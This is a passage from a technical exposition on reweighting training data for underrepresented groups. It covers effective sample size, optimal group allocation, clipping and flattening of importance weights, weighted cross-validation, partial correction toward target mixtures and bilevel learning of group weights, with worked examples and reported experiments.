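$$\frac{2L^2}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

where L limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, and μ measures the strength of the penalty. In the running example this limit is 2.78 times as high as it would be for 1,000 examples that need no weights. Deep networks do not meet the convexity assumption.

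### More data instead of more weight

A weight of 5 makes the 100 examples from B count as 500, but their average loss still has a variance of σ²/100. With 500 real examples it would be σ²/500. The weights and the extra examples change the expected objective in the same way, but only the extra examples add information about B. The effective sample size shows how much each addition is worth when the target is equal shares:

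| Training examples from A | Training examples from B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 364 |
| 900 | 200 | 655 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A hundred more scans from A add almost nothing, while a hundred more from B nearly double the effective sample size.

Rolf and colleagues ask what someone should do who can choose both the group sizes and the weights. Keep the total number of examples n and the target mixture fixed, and look for the group sizes that minimise the variance. At the best allocation, one more example must reduce the variance by the same amount in every group, since otherwise moving an example from one group to another would help. The reduction is about q_g²σ_g²/n_g², so

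$$n_g \;\propto\; q_g\,\sigma_g, \qquad w_g \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sigma_g}$$

Their Proposition 1 states that, for a fixed model, if the weights are not roughly proportional to 1/σ_g, some other combination of weights and group sizes has the same expected value and a lower variance. Groups weighted above this ideal should get more data and less weight, and groups weighted below it should get the reverse. Survey samplers have used the same rule for group sizes since at least Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper.

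If the loss variances are equal, the best sample has the target proportions, and every weight is 1. Suppose instead that the losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 on A and 0.4 on B. For a target of equal shares, the best 1,000 examples are then 333 from A and 667 from B, with weights of 1.5 and 0.75. The variance is 0.00009, compared with 0.00010 for 500 of each and 0.00041 for the original 900 and 100. Most of the gain comes from correcting the large imbalance, and adjusting the group sizes further adds little. That further adjustment would require knowing σ_g, which depends on the model and is unknown until the data have been collected and a model trained.

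### How much data each group should get

Proposition 1 is about measuring the loss of a fixed model. To find the data from which a model would learn best, one needs to know how the group risks fall as the dataset grows. Rolf and colleagues assume a power law:

$$R_g \;\approx\; a_g\,n_g^{-k} + b_g\,n^{-m} + c_g$$

The first two terms are those described earlier for the group's own examples and the total number of examples. The term c_g is the loss that remains however much data there is. The exponents k and m are the same for every group.

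One of their examples shows where such a formula could come from. Suppose house prices in two cities rise at the same rate with floor area and other features, but start from different levels. Houses in both cities help estimate the shared rate, but only a city's own houses help estimate its starting level. With ordinary least squares, uncertainty about the starting level adds a term proportional to 1/n_g to the city's expected squared error, so k = 1. The noise in prices is the same in both cities, so they also have the same a_g.

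The best group sizes minimise the sum of the group risks weighted by the target shares. Only the first term depends on how one divides a fixed total among the groups. Setting the benefit of one more example equal across groups, as before, gives

$$p_g^{*} \;\propto\; (q_g\,a_g)^{1/(k+1)}$$

With k = 1 and equal constants, each group's share of the sample should be proportional to the square root of its share of the population. For a population that is 90% A and 10% B, the square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, a ratio of 3 to 1, so B should make up 25% of the sample. With 1,000 examples and a_g = 1, the part of the average loss that depends on the group sizes is then 0.9/750 + 0.1/250 = 0.0016. It would be 0.0020 if B made up either 10% or 50% of the sample.

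This only appears to conflict with Proposition 1. The variance of a fixed model's average loss contains q_g²/n_g, so a small group counts for very little, and proportional sampling is best when the loss variances are equal. The average loss of a trained model contains q_g/n_g, so small groups count for more, and the first few hundred examples from a group reduce its risk much more than later ones do.

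With equal constants, the power law implies that any group smaller than the average group should get at least its population share of the sample, and so should some larger groups. For example, if four groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population, their best sample shares with k = 1 are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%. The second group gets more than its population share even though it is larger than average. If the constants differ, a group that benefits more from its own data should get more of the sample. A small group could then get less than its population share if the model can learn almost everything it needs for that group from the others' data.

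The 25% figure depends heavily on the exponent k, falling to 19% for k = 0.5 and 11% for k = 0.05. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to real data, letting the exponents differ between groups, their estimates of k ranged from 0.02 to 0.54. They caution against reading much into any one estimate. Many combinations of parameters fitted about equally well, so the direction of the advice is better supported than the amount.

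### Tests on five datasets

In 2021, Rolf and colleagues tested how group sizes and weights interact. For each of five datasets, they kept the number of training examples fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They compared ERM with importance weighting and, on the two image datasets, with Group DRO.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Model | Effect of weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
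| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing in a photograph moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | Neural network | Helped, mostly when one group was nearly absent |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 and over, under 55 | Neural network | Helped, mostly when one group was nearly absent |
| Goodreads | A reader's rating, from the text of the review | History books, fantasy books | Logistic regression | Raised the loss |
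| Mooc | Whether a student earns a course certificate | At most secondary education, more | Random forest | Little effect |
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Women, men | Random forest | Little effect |

For a population that is 10% animals, the average loss on CIFAR-4 rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. On ISIC, it rose when older patients made up less than 20%. Between these extremes, changing the mixture hardly affected the average loss but often changed the losses on individual groups considerably. A developer could therefore often choose a mixture that helps the worse-off group without raising the average loss much.

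Importance weighting and Group DRO helped most where one group had almost no data. Their advantage over ERM shrank at the best mixtures, and neither did as well on a badly composed dataset as on a well composed one. Group DRO reduced the losses on individual groups more than importance weighting did.

The comparison slightly favours the weighted methods because Rolf and colleagues tuned those methods separately for different mixtures but used a single setting for ERM. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the tuning. On the image datasets, they also applied the weights by drawing examples from the rare group more often rather than by multiplying the losses.

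Weighting most clearly did harm on Goodreads, possibly because of the loss of precision. The fitted power law depended heavily on the total number of reviews, so a review of either genre helped with both. Weights would then do little to correct the model but would still make the data less informative. On CIFAR-4, by contrast, a group's improvement came almost entirely from its own examples.

Rolf and colleagues also tried using a small first sample to plan a larger one. They fitted the power law to 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each genre and used it to predict which mixture of genres in a new sample would give the lowest worst-group loss. On average over ten trials, models trained on the resulting datasets had a lower worst-group loss than models trained on datasets with equal or population shares, and their average loss was no higher. But the recommended mixture varied widely between trials.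 For a new sample of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%, and for 40,000 reviews it ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

More data does not always help, although under the power law it would. Of the 16,965 training images in the full ISIC collection, 7,401 came from one study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving out that study raised the probability of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one, in images from the other studies, from 0.890 to 0.905.

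Thinner evidence from other experiments also suggests that weights are an imperfect replacement for data. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, Vogel and colleagues removed images to distort the mixture, and weights recovered less than half of the lost accuracy with a linear classifier. Tests with a small neural network went less well. In 2026, Asiaee and Aryan ran experiments on the Adult data and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Weights that moved the training mixture only part of the way to the target consistently did as well as the alternatives or better.

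## Normalising, clipping and flattening the weights

A developer who cannot collect more examples from a rare group can still make the weighted loss less noisy. Normalising the weights removes the part of the noise that comes from chance variation in how many examples each group contributes, with almost no drawback. Clipping and flattening reduce the noise further by making the weights less unequal, but they also change the mixture that the model is trained for.

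### Dividing by the observed shares

Suppose a hospital draws 1,000 training scans at random from an archive that is 90% A and 10% B. The weights for equal shares, based on these known sampling probabilities, are 0.556 for A and 5 for B. But a random sample rarely contains exactly 100 scans from B. The number has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so 110 would not be unusual.

Take a model with a mean loss of 0.2 on A and 1.0 on B, which gives 0.6 on equal shares. If 110 scans come from B and each group's average loss equals its mean, the weighted average is

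$$\frac{890\times 0.556\times 0.2 \;+\; 110\times 5\times 1.0}{1000} \;\approx\; 0.65$$

The estimate is too high only because B happened to supply ten extra scans. Dividing the target shares by the observed shares, 0.89 and 0.11, instead gives weights of 0.562 and 4.55 and a weighted average of 0.6.

To compare the variances, let π_g be the probability of sampling from group g, and μ_g and σ_g² the mean and variance of the model's loss in that group. With weights q_g/π_g, each term of the average varies for two reasons: losses differ within a group, and the group itself is random. Adding the two parts gives

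$$n\,\mathrm{Var} \;=\; \sum_g \frac{q_g^2\,\sigma_g^2}{\pi_g} \;+\; \left[\,\sum_g \frac{q_g^2\,\mu_g^2}{\pi_g} - \Big(\sum_g q_g\,\mu_g\Big)^2\right]$$

If the variance within each group is 0.25, the first sum is 0.69 and the bracketed term is 2.15. Weights based on observed shares fix each group's total weight at exactly q_g, so the bracketed term disappears. The estimate's variance falls from about 2.85/n to about 0.69/n, and with 1,000 examples the standard error falls from 0.053 to 0.026. The effective sample sizes calculated earlier assume such weights, because p_g was the group's share of the actual sample.

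A more common correction, self-normalised importance sampling, keeps the original weights and divides the weighted total by their sum instead of by n. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes it as standard when the weights are known only up to a constant factor, since the factor cancels. The correction adds a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the example, it gives 0.62 for the sample with 110 scans from B, and its variance is about 1.14/n, so it removes much, but not all, of the noise from random group counts.

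In training, dividing by the sum of the weights multiplies every candidate model's loss by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. Computing the weights from the observed group shares can change the ranking. With 110 scans from B, the fixed weights train the model for a population that is 52.7% B, while weights based on the observed shares restore the intended 50%.

### Clipping and flattening

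Normalised weights can still be very unequal. Suppose three makes of scanner supply 800, 190 and 10 of 1,000 training scans, and the target gives each make an equal share. Each scan then has a weight of 0.42 in the large group, 1.75 in the medium one and 33.3 in the small one. The effective sample size is about 84, because ten scans account for a third of the objective.

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap τ with the cap itself:

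$$w_g^{\text{clip}} = \min(w_g,\ \tau)$$

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, analysed this rule for computer simulations, where each random draw has its own weight. Flattening instead raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1:

$$w_g^{\text{flat}} = w_g^{\lambda}$$

The weights can be flattened by raising them to a power between 0, which gives ordinary training, and 1, which gives the full weights. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) follows Shimodaira's proposal to use intermediate weights, accepting some bias in exchange for stability. Another option is to move the mixture itself part of the way from the training shares to the target shares.

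Each rule produces an effective training mixture, found as before by multiplying the group shares by the new weights and dividing by the total:

| Rule | Large group | Medium group | Small group | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| Full weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 84 |
| Clipping at 10 | 43.5% | 43.5% | 13.0% | 341 |
| Flattening with power 0.5 | 62.5% | 30.5% | 7.0% | 682 |
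| Moving halfway to the target | 56.7% | 26.2% | 17.2% | 270 |

The bias comes entirely from the gap between this mixture and the target. For a fixed model, it is the sum over groups of (r_g − q_g) times the group's risk, where r_g is the group's effective share. Suppose the mean losses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, from the large group to the small one, and the variance within each group is 0.25. The loss on equal shares is 0.3, and the rules estimate it with these errors:

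| Rule | Bias | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | −0.079 | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Full weights | 0 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Clipping at 10 | −0.030 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| Flattening with power 0.5 | −0.056 | 0.019 | 0.059 |
| Moving halfway to the target | −0.040 | 0.030 | 0.050 |

Clipping is the most accurate here, and flattening with power 0.5 is slightly less accurate than the full weights. This ranking depends on how much the groups' losses differ. If the losses were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, clipping at 10 would have a bias of −0.12 and the full weights would be the most accurate by far.

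These figures come from dividing by the sum of the new weights. Ionides's estimator doesn't divide by that sum, so the weight that clipping removes counts as zero loss. In the first case, the small group's contribution would fall from 0.133 to 0.04 with nothing to replace it, and the bias would be −0.093 instead of −0.030.

### Which groups each rule protects

With two groups, the share of B determines the mixture, so each of these rules just sets that share somewhere between its training value and its target value. In the running example of 900 and 100, moving halfway to the target gives B a share of 30%, as does capping the weights at 2.14 or raising them to the power 0.61. All three settings train for the same objective, up to a constant factor, so if one rule did better in a comparison, that would only be because its setting was better.

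With three groups, clipping and moving halfway can no longer produce the same relative weights. Both clipping at 10 and moving halfway reduce the weight of a small-group scan from 80 times that of a large-group scan to about 24 times. But a medium-group scan still counts 4.2 times as much as a large-group scan under clipping, and only 1.9 times as much after moving halfway.

The difference remains when all three rules have an effective sample size of about 340. Clipping at 10 gives the three groups shares of 43%, 43% and 13%. A power of 0.70 gives 52%, 34% and 14%, and moving 42% of the way to the target gives 60%, 25% and 15%. The small group's share hardly varies, so the choice of rule mostly affects how much of the remaining weight goes to the medium group.

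Clipping preserves the ratios between weights below the cap but gives every group above the cap the same weight. If the cap were 10 and two rare groups, making up 1% and 0.1% of the data, both had weights above it, each of their examples would get a weight of 10. The first group would then count ten times as much as the second, as it did before weighting, although the target gave them equal shares. Flattening keeps some of the correction between them. With a power of 0.5, the first group would count about three times as much as the second.

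When the groups are classes, raising the weights to the power 0.5 also halves the ideal shift in a model's log-odds. The formula for converting the outputs back to calibrated probabilities then has to use the ratio of the flattened or clipped weights.

### Caps from simulation theory

Ionides proved that clipped estimates converge to the true value if the cap grows without limit but more slowly than the sample size n. The proof also assumes that the estimated quantity has a finite mean and variance under the target distribution. For weights that average 1, Ionides suggested a default cap of √n. In tests with normal distributions, a cap that grew like n^0.25 left too much bias in large samples, and one that grew like n^0.75 removed too little noise.

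For 1,000 examples the default cap is 31.6, which barely lowers the small group's weight of 33.3. A cap of √n lowers a group's weight only if the group has fewer than q_g√n examples, which is about 10.5 here. The default is mild because it guards against density ratios that grow without limit, which group weights never do. It was not designed to settle how much noise to accept in one particular sample, which is what matters with groups.

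Ionides offers a rule for choosing the cap from the data. For each possible cap, the rule estimates the squared bias and the variance of the clipped average, and subtracts the amount by which noise inflates the squared-bias estimate. It then picks the cap with the smallest total. In the three-group example, the estimated bias of any cap between 1.75 and 33.3 would depend on the losses of just ten scans. The chosen cap would also be suited to one model's loss, so another candidate model might get a different cap.

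A related method limits each weighted term (the weight times the quantity being averaged) instead of the weight alone. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) develops a way to choose that limit with finite-sample guarantees. Ionides prefers to limit the weights, because terms with extreme values may contribute a large part of the true average. This objection to limiting the terms is stronger in training, because once an example's weighted loss passes the limit, small improvements on it no longer reduce the objective, and training no longer pushes the model to correct its worst mistakes.

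Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, propose caps on the weights that make the probability of a large error fall exponentially as the sample grows. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025), which studies clinical trials that randomise treatment repeatedly, shows that the bias from clipping is at most the average weight removed times the size of the affected terms. By the same reasoning, clipping the small group's weight from 33.3 to 10 removes an average weight of 0.233 per example, so if losses lie between 0 and 1, the bias before renormalising is at most 0.233.

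When every example has its own weight, clipping sets all the largest weights to the same value. Vehtari and colleagues instead fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replace each with the value the fitted curve predicts for its rank. If the fitted shape parameter is above 0.7, the estimate is probably unreliable. Neither the smoothing nor this check helps much when there are only a few groups, because there are then only a few distinct weights.

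### Square roots and effective numbers

If the target is equal shares, raising the weights to the power 0.5 makes each group's weight proportional to one over the square root of its size. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, note that practitioners usually tune the power and that several earlier studies found 0.5 to be a robust choice. They offer an explanation based on a simplified network trained with squared loss. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the unweighted network learns to tell the common classes apart √R times sooner than the rare ones. Square-root weights cancel this factor exactly, so with R = 100 they remove a tenfold delay. Real networks are more complicated, so this explanation supports 0.5 only as a sensible starting value.

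Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, derive a different compromise from the idea that new examples increasingly repeat old ones. Suppose each class has N distinct prototypes. If the first n − 1 examples cover E_{n−1} of them on average, the next example repeats a covered one with probability E_{n−1}/N and otherwise adds one more. This gives

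$$E_n = 1 + \beta E_{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The j-th example therefore adds β^{j−1} to the total. Cui and colleagues call E_n the effective number of samples and weight each class by 1/E_n. With β = 0 all weights are equal, and as β approaches 1 each weight approaches one over its class size. Cui and colleagues use one β for the whole dataset because nobody knows N for each class.

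The effective number describes how much distinct content a class contains and, as Cui and colleagues point out, is different from the effective sample size. In the three-group example with β = 0.99 (N = 100), the effective numbers are about 100, 85 and 9.6. The mixture is 71%, 20% and 9%, with an effective sample size of about 590. With β = 0.999, the mixture is 41%, 31% and 28%, and the effective sample size falls to about 115.

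These weights do almost the reverse of clipping. Once a class has many more than N examples, its effective number stops growing, so two large classes of different sizes get nearly the same weight. With β = 0.99, a scan from the medium group counts only 1.17 times as much as one from the large group, compared with 4.2 times under clipping at 10. Classes with far fewer than N examples keep almost the full correction relative to one another, so the rule does little to stabilise training when the noise comes from differences among very small classes.

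Cui and colleagues tested the weights on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They removed training images until the largest class had up to 200 times as many as the smallest, but did not change the balanced test set. At a ratio of 200, with the standard classification loss, β = 0.9999 lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.3% to 31.1%. The same β raised the error on CIFAR-100 from 65.2% to 74.5%, while β = 0.9 lowered it slightly, to 64.3%. At a ratio of 10, β = 0.9999 lowered the error on CIFAR-100 too, from 44.3% to 42.9%.

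For classes of this size, β = 0.9999 is close to weighting by one over the class size, so nearly full weights clearly did harm on CIFAR-100. Cui and colleagues suggest that its narrower classes have fewer prototypes and so need a smaller β. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class. At a ratio of 200, its rarest class has two or three images, compared with 25 in CIFAR-10, and noise from so few images could explain the result without any difference in prototypes. The best settings they report also match the lowest error of any they tried, which probably exaggerates the gains.

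On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, adding class weights and the focal loss together lowered a 50-layer network's error from 42.9% to 38.9%. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) explains that the focal loss counts examples less if the model already classifies them well. The same combination lowered the error on ImageNet from 23.9% to 22.7%, although ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size and the class weights could have had little effect there. Some of the gain on iNaturalist may therefore have come from the focal loss.

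### Choosing the cap or the power

The best setting depends on the data, so people usually choose it by training with several settings and comparing the models on validation data, which is kept out of training. In cross-validation, they split the data into parts, train on all but one, and measure the loss on the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, then average the losses.

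If the held-out examples follow the training mixture, their plain average loss measures performance on the wrong mixture. In the three-group example, the small group would make up 1% of the objective, which would tend to favour weak weights. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore weight the held-out losses by the full importance weights, whatever power they used in training. The identity for a fixed model applies because a held-out example has no influence on the model it tests. When each split leaves out one example, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss after training on n − 1 examples. The proof covers any loss and any training method, and they note that it also works for changes in class shares.

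They compared the two kinds of cross-validation in simulations, choosing the power from 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. One simulation used a straight line to predict a curve in a region with few training points. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 with weighted validation, 0.356 with ordinary validation and 0.069 with the best power in each run. In a classification problem, the error rates were 10.8% with weighted validation, 13.2% with ordinary validation and 9.0% with the best power in each run.

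The gains were smaller on recordings of brain activity, where a classifier predicted which of two movements a person intended. Flattened weights with the best possible power did better than ordinary training on 8 of 14 datasets. When weighted validation chose the power, they did better on five and worse on one. Each test set contained at most 126 recordings, so an improvement on any single dataset could easily be due to chance.

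Sugiyama and colleagues caution that an unbiased estimate can still lead to a poor choice if its variance is high. Weighted validation has the same variance problem as weighted training, usually with fewer examples. Setting aside a fifth of the scans in the three-group example gives validation groups of 160, 38 and 2. The effective sample size is about 17, and the two scans from the small group account for 94% of the variance. If losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the validation loss has a standard error of 0.12. Comparing two settings on the same scans cancels some of this noise, because the same scans tend to have high losses under both models. Computing the weights from the validation set's observed group shares also removes the noise from random group counts. Clipping the validation weights would reduce the noise too, but the comparison would then favour models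 suited to the clipped mixture.

Asiaee and Aryan tested validation under these conditions on the Adult income data, with women making up 1% of the training examples and half of the target. They used weighted cross-validation to choose how far to move from the target shares back towards the training shares. With 500 training examples, about five of them women, accuracy over 20 runs averaged 82.1% without weights, 81.3% with full weights and 82.3% with the chosen compromise. Accuracy also varied about four times as much between runs with full weights as with the other two methods. With 200 examples, accuracy was 81.4% with the compromise and 81.5% without weights. About two of those examples were women, so at least one of the three cross-validation parts would have contained none. In both cases, validation avoided most of the harm from the full weights but improved little or not at all on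 ordinary training.

A larger validation set would make the choice more reliable but leave fewer examples for training. Holstege and colleagues accept this trade-off when they tune group weights directly on held-out data. As in training, new examples from the rarest group help most. Adding 20 scans from the smallest group to the validation set, whose groups have 160, 38 and 2 scans, would raise its effective sample size from about 17 to about 115.

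## Finding the best weights for a limited sample

Full importance weights remove the bias from the training objective but make it noisier, and the noise affects the trained model. Holstege and colleagues therefore define the best weights as those that produce models with the lowest expected loss on the target mixture, averaged over all the training samples one might have drawn. In a limited sample, these weights are usually weaker than the full weights, and for a simple regression one can calculate how much weaker.

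### A regression with two groups

Take again the two cities, now called A and B, whose house prices rise at the same rate but start from different levels:

$$y = a_g + x^{\top}\beta + \varepsilon$$

Here a_g is the intercept of city g, x is a list of d features, β holds their effects, and ε is noise with variance σ². The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and have the same distribution in both cities. The model is a linear regression that doesn't take the city as an input, so both cities share its d slopes and one intercept. City B's shares of the training, target and effective training mixtures are p, q and r, respectively. The weights determine r.

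With unlimited data, the regression finds the right slopes, and its intercept is the average of the two cities' intercepts under the effective mixture. If Δ is the gap between the intercepts, predictions are off by (1 − r)Δ in B and by rΔ in A. The average squared error on the target mixture, called the bias term, is then

$$\Delta^2\big[\,q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)\,r^2\,\big] \;=\; \Delta^2\big[\,q(1-q) + (r-q)^2\,\big]$$

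No single intercept can remove the q(1 − q) part. The rest is zero when r = q, which the full weights achieve.

With limited data, noise in the prices also causes errors in the estimated parameters. Each of the d + 1 parameters adds about σ²/n_eff to the expected squared error, where n_eff is the effective sample size for the mixture r. This gives the variance term:

$$\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n}\left[\frac{r^2}{p} + \frac{(1-r)^2}{1-p}\right] \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n}\left[1 + \frac{(r-p)^2}{p(1-p)}\right]$$

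It is lowest when r = p, which means no weights.

Starting from the full weights, a small move back towards the training share always helps if there is any noise. The bias term grows with the square of the distance from q, so the first small step costs almost nothing, while the variance term starts to fall immediately. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the best share:

$$r^{*} = \frac{q + \eta\,p}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\Delta^2\,p(1-p)}$$

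This is an average of the target share and the training share, with η as the relative weight on the training share.

In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 training examples come from B and the target is equal shares. Let the intercepts differ by 1, the noise variance be 1, and the model have 50 parameters. Then η = 50/90, or 0.556, and the best share for B is 0.357. The table gives the expected loss above the noise variance, which no model can avoid:

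| Weights | B's effective share | Bias term | Variance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.050 | 0.460 |
| Full (0.556 and 5) | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.389 |
| Best (0.714 and 3.57) | 0.357 | 0.270 | 0.087 | 0.357 |

The best weights count each example from B five times as much as one from A, instead of nine times. Compared with the full weights, they add 0.020 of bias and remove 0.052 of variance.

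The best share moves towards the target share as the training set grows. With 10,000 examples, the best share for B is 0.479, and cutting the number of parameters from 50 to 5 instead gives the same result. Halving the gap between the intercepts in the original example lowers the best share to 0.224, because a wrong mixture then does less damage. When η is above 1, the best share is closer to the training share than to the target share, so training without weights beats using the full weights. In the original example, this happens with fewer than about 556 training examples.

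These formulas are approximations for large samples. They leave out effects such as chance correlations between the features and the city, which would add about 0.03 to the loss with full weights and less than 0.01 without weights, so the true optimum here is probably a little below 0.357.

### Shrinking towards the training mixture

Asiaee and Aryan derive a similar rule for a much wider range of models. They assume a smooth convex loss whose gradients are never longer than some limit L, and a strongly convex penalty, such as one on the squares of the parameters. For two groups with n_A and n_B examples, the trained model's expected loss on the target exceeds that of the best penalised model by at most

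$$C_{\text{bias}}\,(r-q)^2 + C_{\text{var}}\left(\frac{r^2}{n_B} + \frac{(1-r)^2}{n_A}\right), \qquad C_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\beta G^2}{2\mu^2}, \quad C_{\text{var}} = \frac{2\beta L^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here β measures how sharply the loss can curve and μ the strength of the penalty. G is the length of the difference between the two groups' loss gradients, both taken at the best penalised model for the target mixture. A large G means the groups need different parameters.

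The share that minimises the bound is

$$r^{*} = (1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,p, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{4L^2}{G^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

The constants β and μ cancel. If G is a fifth of L in the running example, η is 1.11 and the best share for B is 0.29. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage because it pulls an unbiased but noisy estimate towards a more stable value. Asiaee and Aryan compare it to James–Stein estimation, which lowers the total error in estimates of several averages by pulling them all towards a common value.

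If the two gradients are equal, G is zero and no choice of mixture causes bias. The bound is then lowest at the training mixture, so it is best not to weight. Asiaee and Aryan describe this as the case where both groups share a best predictor, which corresponds to equal intercepts in the regression. The conclusion is consistent with Shimodaira's result that correctly specified models do best with equal weights. A penalty can move the model away from the shared predictor to a point where the gradients differ, in which case G is not exactly zero.

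The formula minimises an upper bound on the loss, not the loss itself. L is an upper limit on the gradient length of every example. If typical gradients are only a third as long, the noise they cause is at most about a ninth of what the bound allows for, and the formula moves the mixture too far back towards the training shares. But the bias constant is also a worst-case figure, so the formula can instead move the mixture too little. The bound is better evidence for a compromise between the two mixtures than for any particular value of γ.

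Asiaee and Aryan choose γ from 0, 0.1, ..., 1 using the weighted cross-validation described earlier. They suggest the same rule, with a single γ, for more than two groups. A single γ is easy to tune, but the best mixture may not lie between the training and target mixtures. Suppose the large and medium groups share a best predictor in the example of three scanner makes with 800, 190 and 10 scans. The best mixture then raises only the small group's share and keeps the other two at 800 to 190. Any mixture between the training mixture and equal shares would also raise the medium group's share relative to the large group's, which adds noise without removing bias.

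### Tests of partial correction

To check the predicted shape of the loss, Asiaee and Aryan simulated 2,000 training examples, 10% of them from a rare group whose features related to the label differently. The target was equal shares for the two groups. As the rare group's effective share rose from 10% to 50%, the target loss fell until the share reached about 30%, then rose. At that low point, the loss averaged 0.542 over 20 runs, compared with 0.551 without weights and 0.556 with full weights. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 0.04.

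They also tested real data, the Adult income data and the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. They selected the training examples so that women (in Adult) or Black defendants (in COMPAS) made up 10%, 20% or 30%, and tested on equal shares. These are the accuracies at 10%, averaged over 20 runs:

| Data and model | No weights | Full weights | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
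| Adult, boosted decision trees | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 65.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

Most of the gain comes from using any weights at all. Partial correction adds 0.1 to 0.3 points over full weights, which is less than the run-to-run variation of 0.5 to 1.0 points in the accuracy of logistic regression with full weights.

In the earlier test with about five women among 500 training examples, the target loss followed the same pattern as the accuracy. It was 0.409 without weights, 0.427 with full weights and 0.407 with partial correction.

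### Fairness comparisons with the wrong baseline

To measure how much a fairness constraint lowers accuracy, researchers often compare a constrained model with an ordinary one. Asiaee and Aryan warn that this comparison can mislead if the training data underrepresent a group, because the ordinary model is then trained for the wrong mixture of groups. A constraint that happens to move the effective mixture towards the target can raise accuracy. The gain then seems to come from fairness itself, although weights alone might have raised accuracy more. They recommend correcting the mixture first and using the corrected model as the baseline.

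The demonstration uses 1,000 training examples from the Adult dataset, 5% of them women, with a target of equal shares of women and men. The constraint is demographic parity, which requires the model to give positive predictions to men and women at the same rate. The ordinary model was right 74.8% of the time and the constrained model 76.2%, so the constraint appeared to add 1.4 points. But partial correction without the constraint reached 77.5%, which is 1.3 points higher than the constrained model.

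These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In another test with 1,000 examples from the same data, ordinary training reached 82.3%, even though women made up only 1% of the training set. The main Adult results don't show the reversal either. With women at 10%, partial correction reached 83.1% without the constraint and 78.5% with it, a drop of 4.6 points. Measured against the unweighted model's 82.8%, the drop would have been 4.3 points. The baseline mattered more on COMPAS. With Black defendants at 10%, full weights reached 66.5% without the constraint and 61.8% with it, a drop of 4.7 points. Measured against the unweighted model's 65.2%, the drop would have been 3.4 points. The wrong baseline therefore understated the drop on both datasets, but it made the drop look like a gain only in the one demonstration.

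On Adult, full weights also reduced the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 9.8 to 7.9 points. Using ordinary training as the baseline would therefore also overstate how much of the gap only a constraint can remove. Asiaee and Aryan add that when equal treatment is the goal, a constraint shouldn't be dropped just because it reduces accuracy.

### Learning the weights from validation data

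With two groups, trying eleven mixtures is easy. With four groups, there are 286 mixtures whose shares are multiples of 10%, and each one requires training a model. Holstege and colleagues instead search for the best mixture by gradient descent. They set aside part of the data for validation and repeat four steps:

1. Fit the model to the remaining data, with weights that give the current mixture.
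2. Measure its validation loss, using the full weights for the target mixture.
3. Calculate how the validation loss would respond to a small increase in each group's share.
4. Raise the shares that would lower the loss, reduce the others, and rescale them so that they add up to 1.

After 100 or 200 rounds, the method keeps the mixture with the lowest validation loss. This is called two-level or bilevel optimisation, because the search for the best weights contains a search for the best model.

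For step 3, nobody has to retrain the model with slightly different shares. If the model has reached the minimum of its weighted training loss, a standard result of calculus (the implicit function theorem) shows how that minimum moves when a weight changes. The response of the validation loss to group g's share is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial r_g} \;=\; -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \hat R_g$$

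where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, and the last factor is the gradient of the group's average training loss. This is the influence function that Qiao and colleagues use, with a group's average loss in place of a single example's. Because the shares must add up to 1, only differences between the groups' responses affect the update.

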